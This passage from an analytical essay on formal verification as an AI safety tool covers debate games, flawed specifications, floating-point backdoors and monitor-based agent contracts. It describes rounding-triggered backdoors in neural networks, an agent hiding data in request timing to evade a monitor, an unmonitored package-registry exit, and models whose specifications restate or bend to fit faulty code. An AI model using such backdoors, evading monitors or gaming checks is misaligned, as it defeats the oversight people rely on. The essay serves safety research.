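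Even a strong, willing challenger doesn't guarantee that the second premise holds, because the game may reward persuasion instead of truth. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the long critiques won debates without being right. In one of their tests, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the referee and continued each round until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that such games train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, a skill it could also use to manipulate people.

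The fourth premise is the hardest to accept for a safety proof. A company that uses an AI researcher for many small tasks may be able to repeat a few of them and discard false results, but relying on a single false safety proof could cause irreversible harm. None of these experiments comes close to showing an error rate low enough to justify relying on such a proof.

The experiments also provide little direct evidence about the safety of AI systems. Their tasks use coloured images, small graphs, short programs, mathematics problems and exam questions, and the players never defend or attack a safety property of an AI system. The test on buggy programs comes closest, and Hammond and Adam-Day say that their current methods should not be understood as guaranteeing safety.

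In a more relevant experiment, researchers could take specifications and environment models that experts have examined carefully, remove an assumption or a hazard from some of them, and measure how often a trained challenger finds the change. They would know the correct answers, at least for the planted flaws. The challenger might learn to recognise how researchers plant flaws, so the test should also include accidental mistakes that people discovered only later.

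## From a proved statement to a deployed system

Even if a prover wins with a valid proof, the deployed system may still do harm. Kang and Kim list four conditions that every safety proof depends on but can't establish. The proof checker must be sound, its theory must be consistent, the formal definitions must express what people mean by "safe", and the model must match the deployed system.

The kernel bugs of 2026 violated the first condition. The second is the same statement for every proof in a given theory, and logicians have studied the consistency of the standard theories for a century. Mathematicians depend on the third condition as well. The fourth is a new claim for each deployed system, and an adversary can test it there.

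### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Suppose an engineer wants a robot arm to move no faster than 0.25 metres per second when a person is within a metre of it. The distance sensor reports values from 20 to 500, in centimetres. The engineer writes, "For every reading d from 20 to 500, if d < 1, the speed is at most 0.25." The engineer meant 1 metre, but d is in centimetres, so no reading meets both conditions. The statement is true of every controller, including one that always runs the arm at full speed. It has a two-line proof, which any sound kernel will accept.

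A program can catch this mistake by searching for a reading that satisfies all the conditions. If there is none, the statement is *vacuous*. Contradictions seem to be fairly uncommon in machine-written specifications. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the specifications that language models wrote for VeriFast, a program-verification tool, were logically inconsistent. It classified 94% of 1,652 errors as compile errors or practical problems, such as missing annotations that the tool needs to complete a proof. These errors take time to fix, but they don't make a bad program look safe.

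Changing the 1 to 100 fixes the vacuous statement, but the property is still weaker than the engineer intended. An arm that moves at 0.2 metres per second and crushes someone against a wall satisfies it. Because there are no contradictions, searching for them won't reveal the problem.

Published theorems can have similar gaps. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes lean-zip, a file-compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. According to one of its main theorems, compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that compressed nothing and left the data unchanged in both directions would also satisfy this theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover decompressing files made by other programs, including files an attacker might send. The library has further proofs about the compression format,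 but someone who read only this theorem could easily overestimate what it guarantees.

### How often language models get specifications wrong

If an AI writes both the specification and the proof, it can choose a statement that is easy to prove. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often language models write bad specifications even without an incentive to cheat. They gave three models a description of a programming-contest problem and a C program, and asked for a formal specification. A verification tool then checked the program against that specification. In 903 cases the program was wrong and the models weren't told, so a faithful specification should have made the check fail.

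| Outcome on 903 faulty programs | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful specification, check fails | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Wrong specification, check fails anyway | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Specification copies the program's mistake, check passes | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Specification too weak, check passes | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Unclear | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| Invalid syntax | 413 | 176 | 390 |

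Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. A faulty program passed in 185 of the 2,709 attempts, or 7%, while correct programs passed only 18% of the time under the same conditions. At these rates, if half of all programs were faulty, about 27% of those that passed would be faulty.

These numbers are approximate. Wang and colleagues sorted the specifications automatically by running tests, and the results agreed only moderately with human judgement. Some of GPT-5.5's many unclear specifications may be valid. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning.

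Another of their results shows that a proof can succeed because the specification merely restates the program. When the program was correct, the models' specifications passed more often if the models were given only the program (23%) than if they were also given the description (18%). In one problem, a shape starts as a single cell and grows by adding all the neighbouring cells, and the program computes the number of cells after n − 1 rounds of growth as 2n(n − 1) + 1. A model given only the program copied this formula into the specification, and the tool proved it immediately. When the model was also given the description, it defined the count step by step, which is closer to the problem statement, but the tool couldn't prove that this definition agrees with the formula. Someone who keeps only the specifications that pass will therefore tend to select ones that restate the program.

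Wang and colleagues had the models first work out the requirements from the description alone, then revise the specification over several rounds of feedback, with a language model judging whether it was faithful. This slightly raised the share of faulty programs with a faithful specification, from 25% to 29%. For GPT-5.5, however, the revision rounds reduced the number of faithful specifications from 256 to 251. A failed check doesn't make clear whether the program or the specification is at fault, so the model may change the specification to fit a faulty program.

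### Attacking a specification

A challenger can refute a specification by describing behaviour that satisfies it but is plainly unsafe, such as the slow arm that crushes someone. A program can confirm that the behaviour satisfies the specification, so a person only has to judge whether the behaviour is unsafe and doesn't need to read the specification. If people disagree about the case, the two sides can debate it.

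*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) uses a simple version of this attack on 110 programs in Dafny, a language with built-in verification. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a specification that also allowed results below −1, which the function should never return. The program passed verification, but the specification failed the tests. Some of these tests were supposed to fail, and the model had to try again if the verifier accepted one. This works well for ordinary functions with known correct results, but for a safety property, someone has to think of the bad behaviour first.

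Each repair may cover only the latest example. After the engineer adds a limit on the arm's force, the challenger can point out that the arm may drop a heavy tool on someone. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI systems to criticise specifications and to find cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. If two teams write specifications separately, a person can rule on each disagreement, but this won't reveal a hazard that both teams missed.

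Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, describes a way to make formal statements easier for people to review. A person first writes the objective in ordinary language, and AI agents look for gaps and contradictions in it. After the proof is finished, the agents restate the theorem in simpler terms, and Lean checks that the original theorem implies the simpler version. The restatement may therefore omit some of what was proved, but it can't add to it. This check could expose the robot arm's vacuous specification, because a natural restatement, "at a reading of 50, the speed is at most 0.25", doesn't follow from the faulty theorem.

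Hickey used the method for five weeks to direct AI agents that wrote software and designed a chip. The project's log of errors found during the mathematical work is numbered up to 256 and includes claims with the wrong scope and mistakes in formal statements. Hickey reports that no incorrect proof entered the record. This is one specialist's account of his own project, so it doesn't show how well other people would review such formal statements.

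### From "never above 1" to "never harmful"

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if people succeeded in writing it. The last column of the table illustrates each level with a medical chatbot.

| Level | Kind of specification | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The developer releases the chatbot as it is |
| 1 | People judge by intuition | Doctors read answers and object to harmful ones |
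| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI | Another model applies the rule "never give harmful advice" |
| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | No answer recommends more than the maximum dose in a fixed table |
| 4 | A logical formula with learned parts | No answer recommends certain drugs if a neural network detects that the patient is pregnant |
| 5 | Parts written by AI and all audited by people | Doctors approve thousands of formal rules that an AI has drafted |
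| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties | Experts write a complete definition of medical harm |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | The specification also settles how to weigh health against other values |

The claim that the two-unit network never outputs a number above 1 belongs at Level 3. It fits on one line, and anyone who knows what the output controls can judge whether 1 is the right limit. "Never gives harmful advice" can't be specified so briefly. Whether advice does harm depends on the patient's body, what the patient does next and many other facts, so the specification would need a detailed environment model. People also disagree about borderline cases. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to find out what a large neural network believes.

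Limited rules can serve as a proxy for harm, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that they may fail when an AI optimises against them. This is *Goodhart's law*: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. For example, a chatbot could obey every dose limit and still recommend a dangerous combination of drugs. Using a neural network to classify answers as harmful has a similar weakness. A proof can at best show that the chatbot never says anything the network would flag, and an untrusted prover can search for harmful answers that the network misses.

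A specification for the whole system is sometimes easier to write than one for its parts. Nobody can formally define which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, but engineers can specify that a car must not hit anything. Similarly, if the chatbot can only order drugs through a dispensing machine, engineers can prove that the machine never releases more than a fixed amount. That property covers one serious harm but leaves out most of what "harmful advice" means.

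### The network as executed

Even with the right specification, a proof about a neural network usually treats its weights and outputs as exact numbers, but the deployed network rounds after almost every operation. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but badly on some real computers.

One of their backdoors calculates

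2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

The exact value of (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 1. A computer using 64-bit numbers also gets 1, but with 32-bit numbers, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴ and the answer is 0. The researchers added this sum to a network that recognises handwritten digits and connected it so that an answer of 0 switched on malicious behaviour. The network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers.

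Other backdoors detect the order in which the computer adds numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴ gives 512. If the computer instead adds the ones after 2²⁴ but before −2²⁴, it loses each 1 to rounding and gets 0. The order can change even with how many inputs the computer handles at once. One backdoored network was 0.11% accurate on a graphics processor when it received images one at a time, and 98.11% accurate when it received them in batches of ten.

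Szász and colleagues tested ten solver configurations, and all of them missed the precision backdoor and the hardest of the three order backdoors. None of the eight deployment settings they tried triggered that last backdoor, but a different setting might. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already used rounding errors to find inputs that contradicted the verdicts of two solvers.

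The solver has to reason about the calculation the deployed computer will perform, so using exact fractions in the proof checker doesn't solve this problem. Szász and colleagues show that bound propagation gives valid bounds for the executed network if it follows the network's order of operations and accounts for its precision and rounding. The operator then has to fix that order, which slows the network down, as measurements of the RepOps library showed. Another option is whole-number arithmetic with a known limit on rounding errors. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for proofs that small input changes don't alter a decision.

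### Software and hardware beneath the proof

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a bug in software that the proofs assumed was correct. The author removed the theorems and documentation from the verified program, lean-zip, so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then had Claude attack it with malformed files. In more than 105 million runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code.

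Claude did find a fault in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. A compressed file can list the size of its contents, and one 156-byte file listed 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. Adding 24 to this number gives a result too large for a 64-bit counter, so it wraps around to 23. The program then reserved 23 bytes and tried to read far more into them, which can overwrite other data. Every version of Lean released up to then had this fault. Claude also crashed the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about, by sending a file with a listed size of several exabytes.

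Verified software can also fail because of the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want hardware that comes with a proof of its own compliance and runs only programs that come with one too.

Hickey's chip shows how far one project has come towards that goal. Lean checked the step from the specification to some of the design files, and other tools checked that later translations preserved the circuit. In the first version submitted for manufacture, 288 of the 902 one-bit memory cells came from files that Lean had checked, and AI agents wrote the design for the other 614. Hickey treats the physics of the manufactured chip as an assumption outside the proof.

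### When the environment model may be wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank environment models:

- Level 0: no explicit model, only assumptions hidden in the training data and the program.
- Level 1: a trained simulator that people can't inspect.
- Level 2: machine-learned models of causes and effects, tested against models that people made.
- Level 3: models of causes and effects that experts have fully audited.
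- Level 4: models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws.
- Level 5: no model, because the property holds in every possible world.

The two-unit network can reach Level 5 if a program first forces each input into the range from 0 to 1. The output then never exceeds 1, whatever the sensor readings are. The claim that the robot arm never hurts anyone can't reach this level, because it concerns people and objects outside the program.

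If a model is only probably right, the guarantee weakens with time. Let ε be the highest probability that the model goes wrong at any step, given that it has been right so far. It is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε, and at the first two with probability at least (1 − ε)². A system that has been proved safe in the model for n steps therefore stays safe in reality with probability at least

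(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For a robot arm that makes 100 decisions per second, with ε equal to one in a million, the bound is 70% after an hour (360,000 steps) and below 0.02% after a day. Keeping the bound at 99% for a year would require an ε of about three in a trillion. Confirming such a low rate by random tests would take about 300 years at 100 tests per second.

The real risk may be much lower than the bound, because many modelling errors are harmless and errors may cluster, as when a faulty sensor gives wrong readings all day. But if an adversary can steer the system into situations where the model is wrong, a small ε estimated from normal operation is little evidence that the risk is low.

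Engineers can reduce the risk by making the model less specific. For example, the model can allow a person to take any path at up to a certain speed instead of predicting where they will walk. The proof then has to cover all of those paths. The system can also check its assumptions while it runs. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, monitors detect when conditions no longer fit the main model, and a backup system takes over. Its smaller set of safety rules needs weaker assumptions.

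### The dispute over provable safety

Tegmark and Omohundro expect proofs to protect people even from AI systems far more capable than humans. In one example, terrorists want an AI to help them design and release a deadly virus. The design software won't produce a molecule without a proof that the molecule is safe for humans. The DNA synthesis machine and the drones that would spread the virus also won't run without safety proofs. People control the specifications, with help from AI. Most of the powerful systems in use would be ordinary verified programs, because Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of neural networks too messy to verify easily.

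Andrew Dickson, a critic of this plan, expects no strong guarantees about what AI systems do in the physical world. He argues that people will at best get guarantees about rough approximations over short periods, because physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of symbolic rules. Other critics distinguish between proving that a program does what its owner wants and proving that it harms nothing else. For example, a program could send a series of innocent-looking requests that trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's database. To rule this out, the proof would need a description of every system the program might reach. Proving that a piece of DNA is harmless would be even harder, because nobody has an exact description of the human body.

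Omohundro replies that physicists already know the fundamental laws behind everyday life, and that a proof doesn't have to simulate a system in detail. For example, conservation of energy limits how far an ideal spring can stretch, and this limit can be proved without calculating the spring's path. He also points to bridges, which engineers build with confidence from precise rules and tables of material properties. A proof checker could confirm that an AI's bridge design follows those rules.

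The appeal to fundamental physics is unconvincing for the virus example. Dalrymple and colleagues, who support this kind of research, concede that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that can't be deduced from physics alone. The bridge example is better. They report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. But engineers developed their rules through long experience with wind, traffic and rust. A hostile AI would deliberately search for a design's weak points, and it could propose designs unlike anything the rules were tested on.

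Dalrymple and colleagues have two further replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be a serious danger, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a safety proof has to cover every plan, not just the one that an attacker needs. They also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, but the assumptions can still be wrong.

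In answering his critics, Omohundro describes a narrower goal of building software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secret keys. This goal is much more plausible, because people design these systems and can keep them simple enough to model. Critics object that a hostile AI could build its own equipment outside the protected infrastructure, and Omohundro agrees that this could be a huge problem.

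### Proofs about an agent's permissions

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) applies the narrower approach to AI agents. Its proofs cover only what the language model can do through its tools, not the model itself. In the paper's example, a security firm uses an agent to test a client's websites. The client allows up to 10,000 requests to subdomains of example.com, using only GET and HEAD, the standard request types for reading pages. The agent may send its reports only to the operator's dashboard.

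A *contract* states these permissions formally, and a monitor checks each action against the contract and the record of earlier actions before letting it through. If a permitted page redirects the agent to admin.example-corp.com, the monitor blocks the next request because that address belongs to a different domain. If a page contains hidden instructions to send the findings to an attacker's site, the monitor blocks that request too.

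The main theorem guarantees that the executed actions always satisfy the contract, even if the model is hostile. The reasoning is the same as for an invariant. An empty record satisfies the contract, and the monitor adds an action only if the longer record still satisfies it. Lean checked the formal core. Moon and Varshney's proof about the PocketFlow framework also holds whatever the agent tries to do.

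This guarantee assumes that every relevant action passes through the monitor and that the monitor receives a correct description of it. For example, a monitor in the core of the operating system can see which server the agent contacts, but encryption hides whether the request is a GET, so the monitor has to read the request before it is encrypted. Kang and Kim make a similar point about isolated test environments, which remove the need to prove that the program inside is safe but require showing that every way out is monitored. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had an unmonitored way out through the package registry.

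Some harmful actions also look permitted. An agent can hide a secret in the timing of its requests or inside an allowed message, and David and colleagues exclude both from their theorem. The contract can also be wrong. The client's letter allows tests of "all subdomains", but a subdomain may lead to another company's server. If the person who writes the contract overlooks this, the theorem will still be true, but the monitor will let the agent probe that server.
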